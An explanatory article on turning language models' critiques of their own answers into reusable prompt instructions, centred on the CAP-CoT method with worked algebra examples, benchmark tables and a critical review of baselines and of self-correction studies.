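# Turning model-written critiques into reusable prompt instructions

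## Critiques, prompts and weights

A large language model can criticise answers as well as write them. A criticism is usually used only to improve the answer it addresses, but a person or the model can rewrite it as a general rule and include that rule in the prompt for every later question. This practice grew out of research on self-correction in 2023 and is now a branch of prompt optimisation, the automatic search for prompt text that raises a score without changing the model. The older alternative is further training, which changes the model's numerical parameters.

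Suppose a model has to solve √(x + 7) = x − 5. It squares both sides, gets x² − 11x + 18 = 0, and reports two solutions, x = 2 and x = 9. Only x = 9 is correct. At x = 2, the left side is 3 and the right side is −3, but squaring hides the difference in sign. A second call that asks the model to look for faults can find the mistake. In *CAP-CoT*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a comment on this kind of mistake: "Step 4 keeps x=2 after squaring although it violates the domain". That comment is no use for other equations, so they rewrite it as a rule about every transformation that can introduce extra solutions. The rule is, in effect, to check each candidate against the original equation after such a step.

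Combining the logarithms in log x + log(x − 3) = 1 (base 10) gives x = 5 and x = −2. This problem has no squaring step and no x = 2 to reject, but a model that follows the rule will still reject −2, which has no real logarithm. The comment about step 4 is a critique, a written account of what is wrong with one answer. The rule about extra solutions is an instruction, which stays in the prompt and applies to later questions.

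### The model, its prompt and its weights

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, write this compactly as

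π_θ(y | x, φ)

which is the probability that a model with weights θ produces answer y when it receives question x together with prompt text φ. Since the answer is a draw from a distribution, the same model can get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday with nothing changed in between.

A rollout is one complete attempt at one task. For a maths problem, it includes the written reasoning and the final answer. For an agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools such as web search or a command line, it is the whole run of actions and results. Rollouts are used for both learning and measurement, and many of the problems in this field come from using the same rollouts for both.

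The prompt φ usually opens with a role prompt, standing text that assigns the model a role. The model acts as a solver when the role prompt is "solve the equation and number your steps" and, with the same weights, as a critic when it is "find the first faulty step and explain the fault". Chen, Zhou and colleagues use one model as the solver, the critic and a third role that writes flawed solutions on purpose. Instructions accumulate in the solver's role prompt as an instruction list, which some papers call a playbook.

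A weight update changes θ instead. In fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights until those answers become more probable. Reinforcement learning needs only a way of scoring. The model produces several rollouts for one question, a grader gives each a reward r, and a common recipe, which Tiwari and colleagues also use, converts the rewards into advantages:

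A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If one of four rollouts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct rollout more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The calculation does not use the reason the wrong ones failed. A critique gives that reason in words, which is a large part of its appeal.

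### Three uses for one critique

Call the critique c. It can change the answer, the prompt or the weights.

To change the answer, the model receives the question again along with its first attempt and the criticism, and writes a new one:

y′ ~ π_θ(· | x, φ, y, c)

Afterwards, φ and θ are unchanged, so the model may well make the same mistake if the same question comes up in a new session.

To change the prompt, someone turns c into an instruction and adds it to φ, giving φ′. Every later question x′ then goes to π_θ(· | x′, φ′). The instruction remains in use after the session ends. It also applies to questions that the solver was already getting right, where it can do harm, and it takes up room in the prompt on every call.

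To change the weights, a developer uses the critique to make training data. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) have an agent examine its own failed attempt, extract a lesson and write up to 24 short examples of the corrected behaviour. They then use these examples to train a low-rank adapter, a set of additional parameters about 0.02% the size of the model. The original weights stay frozen, and the adapter loads when a similar task comes up. Training an adapter takes about a minute and a half on a single high-end GPU, not counting the time to write the examples. The lesson starts as text, like an instruction, but the solver receives it through the adapter's weights instead of reading it in a prompt.

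### Fixing an answer and learning a lesson

"Self-correction" covers both the repair of an answer on the spot and improvement on later questions, and it pays to keep the two apart. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, the gain from an on-the-spot repair is

r(x, y′) − r(x, y)

for that one question. The gain from a lesson in the prompt is

J(φ′) − J(φ)

where J(φ) is the average score under prompt φ over questions that played no part in writing the instruction. The literature has its own names for the split. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) call the on-the-spot kind intra-test-time evolution, and the later survey calls the lasting kind inter-test-time evolution. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, prefer "intra-episode" and "inter-episode".

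A positive number in the first formula is weak evidence about the second, because the critique may contain the answer, or enough of it. For example, "The root 2 is spurious" corrects the solution to the square-root equation but gives no guidance for other problems.

Retrying also helps without any critique or lesson. Kansal and colleagues ran an agent on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that call for web search and other tools. Giving it three independent attempts at each task, and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the score by 10.9 percentage points over the first run. Across 185 earlier failures from three benchmarks, the agent recovered some by plain retrying, but only 42.9% of those recoveries held up through a third encounter with the same task, compared with 67.3% with the trained adapters.

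Results also depend on who decides when to retry. When a grader with the answer key sends back only wrong answers, the model can't lose any right ones, so its total score can't fall. An instruction in the prompt doesn't have this protection, so the model may replace right answers with wrong ones.

In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) test, on both repeated and unseen tasks, a memory that stores written lessons from past tasks and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. Over three passes through the same 165 GAIA tasks, the cumulative share solved rose from 56.36% to 67.88% to 74.55%, against 52.12% for an agent without memory. They warn that these figures show success on repeated tasks, not generalisation to unseen ones, and that the agent without memory did not get the extra attempts. On 301 separate test tasks, with the memory fixed in advance and GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, memory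 raised the score from 48.17% to 52.16%, a gain of twelve tasks. All five rival memory methods scored below the agent without memory, by two to nineteen tasks.

Lessons can transfer to new tasks, but they don't always. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, found that reusing experience was helpful but unstable. It worked when the agent had abstracted a general principle, but when it failed, the agent had often carried over a tactic that suited only the original task.

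### Where the methods came from

The three uses appeared at different times. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used critiques to improve single answers. It uses three prompts to have one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. The cycle repeats up to four times, with the earlier drafts and feedback kept in the model's context. The method worked well where faults were easy to see. GPT-4's score rose from 15.0 to 45.0 on a task that required a sentence containing a long list of given concepts. On maths word problems, three models gained only 0 to 0.2 points. The critic was the weak part, as ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths answers. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 points. These models are old and the numbers are of historical interest, but a critique that misses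 the error cannot help correct it in any of the three uses.

After a failure, the model in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) writes a short reflection on what went wrong and stores it in a memory that it reads when it tries again. The memory usually holds one to three reflections, and the weights never change. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a crude rule triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over successive trials. Reflexion edits the prompt, and its reflections outlast the attempt that produced them, but the next attempt is at the same task, so the result belongs with on-the-spot repair. Chen, Xu and colleagues also place it among methods that use extra computation on one problem and carry no knowledge to the next.

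In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) extended the use of critiques to writing a prompt for all later questions. Their method runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 labelled examples, collects the errors, and asks a model to describe, for four errors at a time, what in the prompt could have caused them. They call these descriptions "gradients", by analogy with the quantities that steer weight training. Another call edits the prompt to remove the described flaw, a third produces paraphrases, and a search procedure keeps the four most promising candidates for the next round, with six rounds in total. On four classification tasks, including the detection of hate speech and fake news, the method beat the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. They measured this on 150 test examples per task, so it is evidence about performance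 on new questions, though the figure is slightly generous because they report the maximum over the final set of prompts.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from prompts to anything a model can criticise, including computer code, molecules and radiotherapy plans. In a system of several linked steps, the model uses criticism of the final output to criticise the step before it, and so on back to the text that needs changing. The paper separates "instance optimisation", which improves one solution, from "prompt optimisation", which looks for a prompt that works across many queries. Its headline results include both. Refining individual solutions raised accuracy from 51% to 55% on a set of hard science questions, while editing a prompt raised it from 77.8% to 91.9% on another task. The original prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the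 new one includes instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the count. These instructions are plainly meant for counting questions, though the prompt still describes the task as "a reasoning question".

The word "gradient" remains in use, although Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that the analogy does not accurately explain how such methods behave.

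### Why edit the prompt at all

Users often have to work with prompts because they can't change a model's weights. As Melcer and colleagues point out, many of the best models are available only through an API, a programming interface that accepts text and returns text, while the company keeps the weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers can't count on it remaining available. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI notified users of its self-serve fine-tuning platform that availability would change. The next day it added a note to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) saying that the platform no longer takes new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to the notice that a customer quoted on the company's forum under the heading *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Other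 companies are making fine-tuning more available. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service built to let customers train models on their own data with a few lines of code.

Prompt editing is also cheap and needs little data. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team (2025) kept the rollouts and grading of reinforcement learning but had the model write down why some attempts beat others, and stored those notes in the prompt. With 100 maths problems and about $18, they raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. They estimate that weight training typically takes thousands of examples and more than $10,000. Their method cost far less, but it started from a frozen 671-billion-parameter model that was already good at the task, whereas the expensive runs trained 32-billion-parameter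 models. Tiwari and colleagues hold that prompt changes alone typically cannot match the gains possible with weight training.

The last advantage of prompt instructions is that people can read them. Someone can find and delete an instruction that causes trouble, but can't do the same with an unwanted habit in the weights. Kansal and colleagues, who favour storing lessons in weights, acknowledge that written lessons remain interpretable and can move between model families, while an adapter works only with the model it came from. However, lessons that help one model may not help another. In *Beyond Final Scores*, lessons that improved GLM-5.2 did nothing for LongCat-2.0, and GLM-5.2 lost its gains when it used LongCat's lessons instead of its own.

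## The full procedure, from one critique to one instruction

CAP-CoT, the method behind the rule about extra solutions, covers the full procedure, from a critique of one answer to an instruction in a reusable prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues published it in April 2026. The name is short for "cycle adversarial prompt" and "chain of thought", which means reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its final answer.

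One model plays all the roles. The solver answers the question, and the challenger writes another solution that looks sound but contains a deliberate mistake. The critic, which the paper calls the feedback agent, compares the two and comments on both, and an editing routine turns its comments into instructions for the solver and for the challenger. "Adversarial" refers only to the planted mistakes, not to tricking a model into producing forbidden content, which is the word's usual meaning in work on prompts.

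### Solver, challenger and feedback agent

Write G for the model, Q for the question and P_S, P_C and P_F for the role prompts of solver, challenger and feedback agent. A cycle opens with two separate calls:

C_S = G(P_S + Q)

C_C = G(P_C + Q)

The plus sign joins two pieces of text, and C_S and C_C are the chains of reasoning that the solver and challenger return. The challenger doesn't see the solver's chain, so it can target the solver's weak points only from the second cycle on, when the feedback agent describes them in the challenger's prompt.

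The solver's prompt starts with four fixed instructions: identify the question, the variables and the constraints; break the problem into steps, each with a premise and a conclusion; check each step before moving on; and finish with a clear answer. The next section, headed "Dynamic Guidelines", is empty at the start and will hold the learned instructions. The solver also has to number its steps so that later comments can refer to them by number.

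In the first cycle, the challenger's attempt includes one or two of four kinds of mistake. A "jump" leaves out a necessary step or check. "Confusion" substitutes a related but wrong concept, quantity or condition. A "fuzzy" chain hides a gap behind vague language, and a "wrapper" puts a wrong central step inside an otherwise fluent explanation. Chen and colleagues avoid larger combinations because the feedback agent would have difficulty identifying which flaw caused the wrong result. The rest of the challenger's solution must be reasonable, because obvious nonsense doesn't help the solver learn. It must also differ enough from the solver's own work to be useful.

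The feedback agent then receives the question, both prompts and both chains:

(F_S, F_C) = G(P_F, Q, P_S + C_S, P_C + C_C)

It splits each chain into units made of a premise, an operation and a conclusion, and pairs units that do the same job in the solution, such as setting the domain, transforming the equation or checking a constraint. A unit without a partner goes down as missing, redundant or alternative. F_S and F_C are the resulting comments for the solver and the challenger, and each comment fills in four fields:

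- chain: the solver's or the challenger's
- step: the number of the step at fault
- issue type: for instance a missing assumption, an incorrect inference or an unclear step
- suggestion: a short fix that the model can act on

None of the three roles sees the correct answer, and the benchmark's grader is used only to report accuracy. The method can therefore be applied to questions without an answer key, but nothing outside the model confirms that a critique is right. The feedback agent is instructed to look for weaknesses in rigour, clarity or checking even when the solver's chain is correct. This should prevent the problem Madaan and colleagues had with ChatGPT, which approved nearly every maths answer it read. It will probably also produce complaints about sound solutions, which the editing routine has to handle.

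### The refinement routine

Chen and colleagues call the routine "structured feedback prompt refinement". It runs once on the comments for the solver and once on those for the challenger. In pseudocode, with the cycle around it:

```
refine(P, F, K):
  1. E = the entries in F that name a logical or procedural
         weakness and give explicit evidence for it
  2. D = each entry in E, rewritten as a general directive
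         without the details of this question
  3. D = the most general directive from each group of
         similar directives in D
  4. return P with at most K directives from D appended

repeat for two or three cycles:
  5. C_S = solver's chain;  C_C = challenger's chain
  6. (F_S, F_C) = feedback agent's comments on both
  7. P_S = refine(P_S, F_S, K)
  8. P_C = refine(P_C, F_C, K)

9. keep P_S; drop the challenger and the feedback agent
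```

The previous section called a "directive" an instruction. After line 9, the system is an ordinary model with a longer prompt, and each new question takes one call. During refinement, each cycle takes three calls, plus any that lines 7 and 8 require.

Of the four stages that Chen and colleagues describe as "deterministic" text editing, only stage 4, which counts directives and pastes them in, fits the description. In stage 2, the earlier comment about step 4 and x = 2 could become a rule about squaring, about equations with roots, about every transformation that can add solutions, or about checking answers in general. Choosing among these generalisations takes judgement, so an automatic system needs another call to a model, which can choose badly. Stages 1 and 3 also take judgement, because stage 1 has to decide what counts as evidence and stage 3 what counts as similar. Setting the temperature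 (the amount of randomness in the choice of tokens) to zero would make these judgements more repeatable, but they could still be poor.

In the prompts in the paper's appendix, the feedback agent writes the general directive itself instead of filling in the four fields. It first describes the flaw in the challenger's chain and assesses whether the solver is protected against it. After the directive, it writes a new assignment for the challenger, such as keeping the arithmetic correct but misreading the direction of an important constraint at an early step. The routine then only has to extract the directive, tidy it and check it for duplicates. This saves a call, but the output format has no place for a step number, which is the easiest kind of evidence for stage 1 to check. Someone building the system today would do better to ask for the four fields and then the directive.

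Before the feedback agent can forward a change to the solver's prompt, it must also be able to state the flaw as a principle that would apply to other questions. It drops any comment that can't be generalised, even a correct one. There are other ways to generalise and merge, some of which make stages 2 and 3 much more elaborate.

### A worked example: √(x − 1) = x − 3

The paper includes a full run of the procedure on one task, solving √(x − 1) = x − 3 over the real numbers. This equation closely resembles the one at the start of the previous section.

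The solver's first chain has five steps.

1. The root requires x − 1 ≥ 0, and since a root is never negative, x − 3 ≥ 0 as well. Together these give x ≥ 3.
2. Squaring both sides gives x − 1 = x² − 6x + 9.
3. Rearranging gives 0 = x² − 7x + 10 = (x − 5)(x − 2).
4. The candidates are x = 2 and x = 5.
5. The answer is {2, 5}.

This is wrong because at x = 2 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The mistake is slightly odd, since the solver worked out in step 1 that x has to be at least 3 but had stopped using that fact by step 5.

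The challenger, assigned a "jump", skips the domain. It squares, factorises and also answers {2, 5}. So the feedback agent is comparing two wrong chains with the same answer. They differ in that the challenger's chain never states the constraint, while the other states it and then ignores it.

The feedback agent's comment on the solver is that steps 4 and 5 keep the candidates without applying x ≥ 3. The proposed fix is to follow a fixed pattern before drawing any conclusion: list the candidates, check them against the constraint, then substitute. The agent's comment on the challenger is that leaving out the domain makes the extra root look valid.

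Take the solver's comment through the routine. It passes stage 1, since it names the steps and the constraint they break. Stage 2 removes the 2, the 3 and the step numbers and leaves, in effect, a fuller version of the rule about extra solutions:

*After any step that can add solutions, such as squaring, test every candidate against the constraints and substitute the survivors into the original equation before answering.*

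Stage 3 has nothing to merge because there is only one comment. Stage 4 puts the instruction under "Dynamic Guidelines", and the solver gets the same equation again. It derives x ≥ 3 and the same two candidates, then discards x = 2 because it is below 3. It substitutes x = 5, finds that both sides equal 2 (√4 = 2 and 5 − 3 = 2), and answers 5.

The paper's other two examples begin with correct answers. In one, Alice drives 100 miles at 50 mph and another 100 at 25 mph, and the question is her average speed. The solver divides 200 miles by 6 hours and gets 33.3 mph. The challenger averages the two speeds and gets 37.5 mph. The feedback agent criticizes the solver's justification as too brief and recommends a reminder that averaging rates requires weighting "by time or distance".

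That reminder is half wrong. Weighting by time gives the right answer:

(2 × 50 + 4 × 25) / 6 = 33.3

Weighting by distance gives the challenger's answer:

(100 × 50 + 100 × 25) / 200 = 37.5

In the rerun, the solver avoided the error and wrote that one can't average the speeds directly unless the legs take equal time or one weights them properly. But an instruction copied faithfully from the critique would allow the error it was meant to prevent. It would also pass all four stages of the routine, since it identifies a weakness, is phrased as a general principle and doesn't duplicate another instruction. Chen and colleagues don't mention this. It is a small slip in an appendix, but a good reason to have someone who knows the subject read the instructions, or to test them on fresh questions.

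The remaining example is a syllogism: if all florps are glibs and some glibs are drams, must some florps be drams? The solver correctly answers no. The feedback agent's critique is that the answer should include a counterexample, and the rerun includes one. In it, a and b are the only glibs, a is the only florp, and b is the only dram.

One of the three examples turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the other two improve the explanation of a right answer. In all three, the solver retries the question that produced the critique, so the examples illustrate well how an instruction is written but don't show whether it helps on other questions.

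### Results on six benchmarks

For that evidence one has to turn to the benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues used six question sets and four models, which they call backbones: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The main results come after three cycles and average three runs. On all six sets and with all four models, CAP-CoT scored higher than every method they compared it with. These are the GPT-4o figures, in per cent:

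| Benchmark | Content | Step-by-step prompting | PromptAgent | Atom of Thoughts | CAP-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 79.5 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 92.5 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| BBH | logic and algorithmic puzzles | 79.8 | 82.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| MMLU-CF | general knowledge | 71.5 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| HotpotQA | combining facts from several texts | 69.5 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 |
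| LongBench | very long texts | 59.5 | 61.0 | 69.5 | 70.4 |

PromptAgent, the method in the table most similar to CAP-CoT, is an earlier one that uses feedback on errors to search for a better prompt. Atom of Thoughts leaves the prompt unchanged and breaks each question into simpler ones when answering. CAP-CoT's gain over step-by-step prompting ranges from 3.0 points on MMLU-CF to 14.5 on HotpotQA. The small gain on MMLU-CF is about what one would expect, since an instruction to check one's steps can't supply facts the model hasn't learned.

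Accuracy rose from the first cycle to the fifth, but only slightly after the third, so Chen and colleagues settled on three. They chose that number using scores on the same benchmarks they report, which makes the result look a little better than it is.

The ablation, which removes parts of the system to see what each contributes, is more informative than the main table. It uses GPT-4o-mini on MATH. The top row, ordinary step-by-step prompting, comes from the main results.

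| Set-up | Accuracy (%) | Added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 78.3 | |
| Solver prompt alone | 82.5 | 4.2 |
| Solver and feedback agent | 83.8 | 1.3 |
| Solver, feedback agent and challenger | 87.2 | 3.4 |

Of the 8.9-point gain between top and bottom, 4.2 points (47%) are present before the feedback agent writes anything. These appear to come from the four fixed instructions, which anyone can copy into a prompt in a minute. Critiques of the solver's own chain, without a challenger, add 1.3 points, or 13 questions in every thousand. The challenger adds most of the rest.

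The plain critique, which is what most people would build, adds only about one point. The model reads its own solution and writes instructions without an answer key or a contrasting chain. A challenger may help because it gives the feedback agent a specific flaw, so the agent only has to ask whether the solver is protected against it. But a challenger also gives the agent more text to comment on and probably leads to more instructions in the final prompt. The ablation can't separate these explanations because no run holds the number of instructions fixed.

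The kind of mistake planted first hardly affects accuracy. In another test, Chen and colleagues restricted the challenger to a single kind in the first one or two cycles. Accuracy on MATH was between 86.5 and 86.9, compared with 87.2 when all four kinds were available, and the differences on GSM8K and BBH were just as small. In later cycles the challenger moved on to mistakes outside the starting list, such as reversing an inequality or relying on an unstated premise. A builder can start with one kind of error and use the feedback to choose later ones.

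Chen and colleagues also claim that the refined solver's accuracy varies less. In the ablation, "mean variation" falls from 4.15 for the solver prompt alone to 2.62 for the full system. The direction is plausible, but the size of the drop is hard to determine. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.29 over three runs for the full system on the same benchmark and model. In a separate experiment that varied the temperature from 0 to 1, mean variation was below 1.0 by the third cycle, although more randomness ought to produce more variation.

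### Doubts about the baselines

The 78.3 in the top row probably comes from another team's experiment. Teng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, report the same figure for GPT-4o-mini on MATH, and their other baselines for that model exactly match those in the CAP-CoT paper. They used the first 1,000 test questions and included only problems with numerical answers. The full test set has 5,000 questions, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. For HotpotQA and LongBench, Teng and colleagues report F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one, while Chen and colleagues say they use standard accuracy throughout.

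Reusing published baselines is common and saves money, but it makes the comparison here less reliable. If 78.3 and 82.5 come from different question samples or settings, some of the 4.2-point difference may come from the change in setup rather than the four fixed instructions. The increase from 82.5 to 87.2 is more reliable because all three ablation rows come from the same experiment, with five runs each at temperature 0. The most defensible figure for the learned instructions is therefore 4.7 points, about half the headline gain.

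The DeepSeek-V3 results raise a more serious doubt, because two other groups measured higher scores for the model without any learned instructions than Chen and colleagues measured with them. On MATH, Chen and colleagues report 78.5 with step-by-step prompting and 87.5 with CAP-CoT. The model's developer reports 90.2 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), using a default prompt on a 500-question selection from MATH. Teng and colleagues got 94.4 with step-by-step prompting, and 96.2 on GSM8K, where CAP-CoT reaches 96.0.

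A limit on answer length may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed 8,192. An earlier DeepSeek model, after training on long worked solutions, averaged 1,510 tokens per answer on the 500-question set, so a limit of 2,048 could easily truncate the harder solutions. Whatever the cause, a method has more room to help a solver performing below its ability, so the nine-point gain on DeepSeek-V3 isn't a reliable guide to the gain on a well-configured system.

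The models and the test are also old. The default model, GPT-4o-mini, was already the small, cheap option when it came out in July 2024 (OpenAI, *GPT‑4o mini*, 2024). Vals AI stopped adding new models to *MATH 500*, its public leaderboard for the 500-question set, because scores had saturated. The best score in January 2026 was 96.4%. The leading entries are mostly reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, often with checks and second attempts. Chen and colleagues make no claim about such models. An instruction to substitute candidates back into the equation may be much less useful to a model that already does so unprompted.

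### Missing details

Chen and colleagues leave out several settings that anyone rebuilding CAP-CoT has to choose, including the value of K (the limit on new directives) and how similar two directives must be before the routine merges them. A strict similarity threshold fills the prompt with near duplicates, while a loose one may fold a useful specific check into a general one that amounts to little more than "be careful".

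The effect of K also depends on how many questions the refinement ran on. If K limits each update, three cycles on a single question add at most 3 × K instructions to the solver's prompt. Three cycles on each of 100 questions could add 300 × K, or 900 instructions for K = 3, before merging across updates. A prompt that long would take more compute to run and more time to review.

The paper also doesn't specify which questions were used to refine the prompts. This is the most important omission, because the meaning of the scores depends on it. Chen and colleagues could have refined one prompt on a few of MATH's 7,500 training problems, then tested it unchanged on the test set. The gain would then show that instructions carry over to new questions. Or they could have run the three cycles separately on each test question and had the solver answer it again with its new prompt. This would be a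 legitimate way to raise accuracy, because no role sees the answer key, but each instruction would have been used only on the question it came from.

Some of the wording fits the second reading. The first cycle draws its error types "for each query", and all three worked examples return to the original question. Chen and colleagues also report that CAP-CoT uses more tokens per question than step-by-step prompting, and attribute this to the extra output from the challenger and the feedback agent in each cycle. If they had refined one prompt and reused it on thousands of test questions, that output would add very few tokens per question. But they also describe a "single deployed solver" whose prompt they keep after refinement, and they contrast CAP-CoT with methods that deliberate at length on every test question, which fits the first reading. The description isn't enough to decide between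 them.

The experiments also don't compare the procedure with training the model's weights. All the rival methods use prompting, sampling, search or debate and leave the weights fixed, so the results don't show whether a learned instruction can replace fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A builder with access to the weights could test this on MATH by using the same training problems to refine the prompt and to train the model, then scoring both on the test set.

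## Getting critiques worth learning from

The critic in CAP-CoT works without an answer key, and its comments on the solver's own reasoning added only 1.3 points on MATH. Builders can often give a critic more information, such as the correct answer or the output of a test. These options differ in price and availability.

| What the critic receives | Cost | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | One more model call | Everywhere |
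| The correct answer | Writing or buying an answer key | Practice questions, but rarely live ones |
| Output from tests or tools | Writing the tests and running them | Code, calculation, formal logic, facts that a search can confirm |
| The same material, but the critic is a stronger model | A higher price per call, or training a critic | Wherever a better model exists |
| A wrong answer for comparison | At least one more model call | Everywhere, if a model writes the wrong answer |

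A builder can combine these, for example by using CAP-CoT's challenger, which supplies the comparison in the last row, alongside an answer key.

A builder who writes instructions needs an answer key only for a set of practice questions, and the set can be small. Melcer and colleagues used 30 per task. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, object that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask a model for them. That is a fair objection to repairing one answer at a time, but a weaker one to writing instructions.

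### Unaided critiques

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information. The best-known evidence against it comes from Huang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 answer 200 school word problems from GSM8K, review its answers and try again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When they used the answer key to stop the process at the first correct answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one unaided review.

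They also re-examined the sentence-writing task where Self-Refine had done so well. The feedback prompt had described the task more fully than the initial prompt. With a better initial prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. This suggests that good advice helps more in the initial prompt than in a later review, which is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions.

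Those models are long out of date. For a current picture, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models in June 2026. These are the accuracies before and after an unaided revision, in per cent:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
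| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

SAT asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, and the gains on SAT were by far the largest. Revision broke right answers on at most 2.1% of the SAT questions, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), which tests expert knowledge, the Gemini model repaired 10.6% of the answers and broke 9.3%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each type of BBEH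 puzzle. The ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65).

Unaided review works better now than it did in 2023, mainly where the model can check its answer against something in the question. But the comparison favors unaided review, because a revised answer took two or three calls and the baseline took one. The study didn't test a majority vote among the same number of independent answers. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on GSM8K in 2023, in which three copies of a model debating one another scored 83.0% after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

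Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covers 29 open-weight models and is less encouraging. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang gives a formula that explains much of this. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it breaks, then

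net change = (1 − a) × R − a × H

An accurate solver has few wrong answers to repair and many right answers that revision can break. Revision therefore raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below R / (R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers repaired and H is the share of right answers broken. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at about 86.5%. The model started at 89.3%, so revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

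Some of the large gains probably have little to do with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K in Zhang's tests, but it started from 17.4%. *Unleashing the True Potential of LLMs* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 77.4% on the same test for a Llama 3 model less than half the size. The most likely explanation is that many of the first answers were cut short or badly formatted, and the second pass fixed those problems.

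The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tried five wordings on 11 models, again on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it the least, and more forceful requests to change the answer caused more errors than they corrected. This is a reason for caution about critics that must always find a fault, such as the feedback agent in CAP-CoT.

### Adding tests, tools and answer keys

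Code is the easiest place to get outside evidence, because a computer can run it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, had the open model Qwen2.5-Coder solve programming-contest problems and then revise its solutions with different kinds of feedback. All figures are percentages of the problems:

| Feedback | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
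|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | | |
| The model's own critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| The model's own critique, written from the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| A trained critic, without tests | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

With an unaided critique, the model fixed almost as many solutions as it did with raw test results, but it broke nearly as many as it fixed. Raw test results alone weren't much better. The model did well only when it used the test results to write an explanation of the fault before revising the code.

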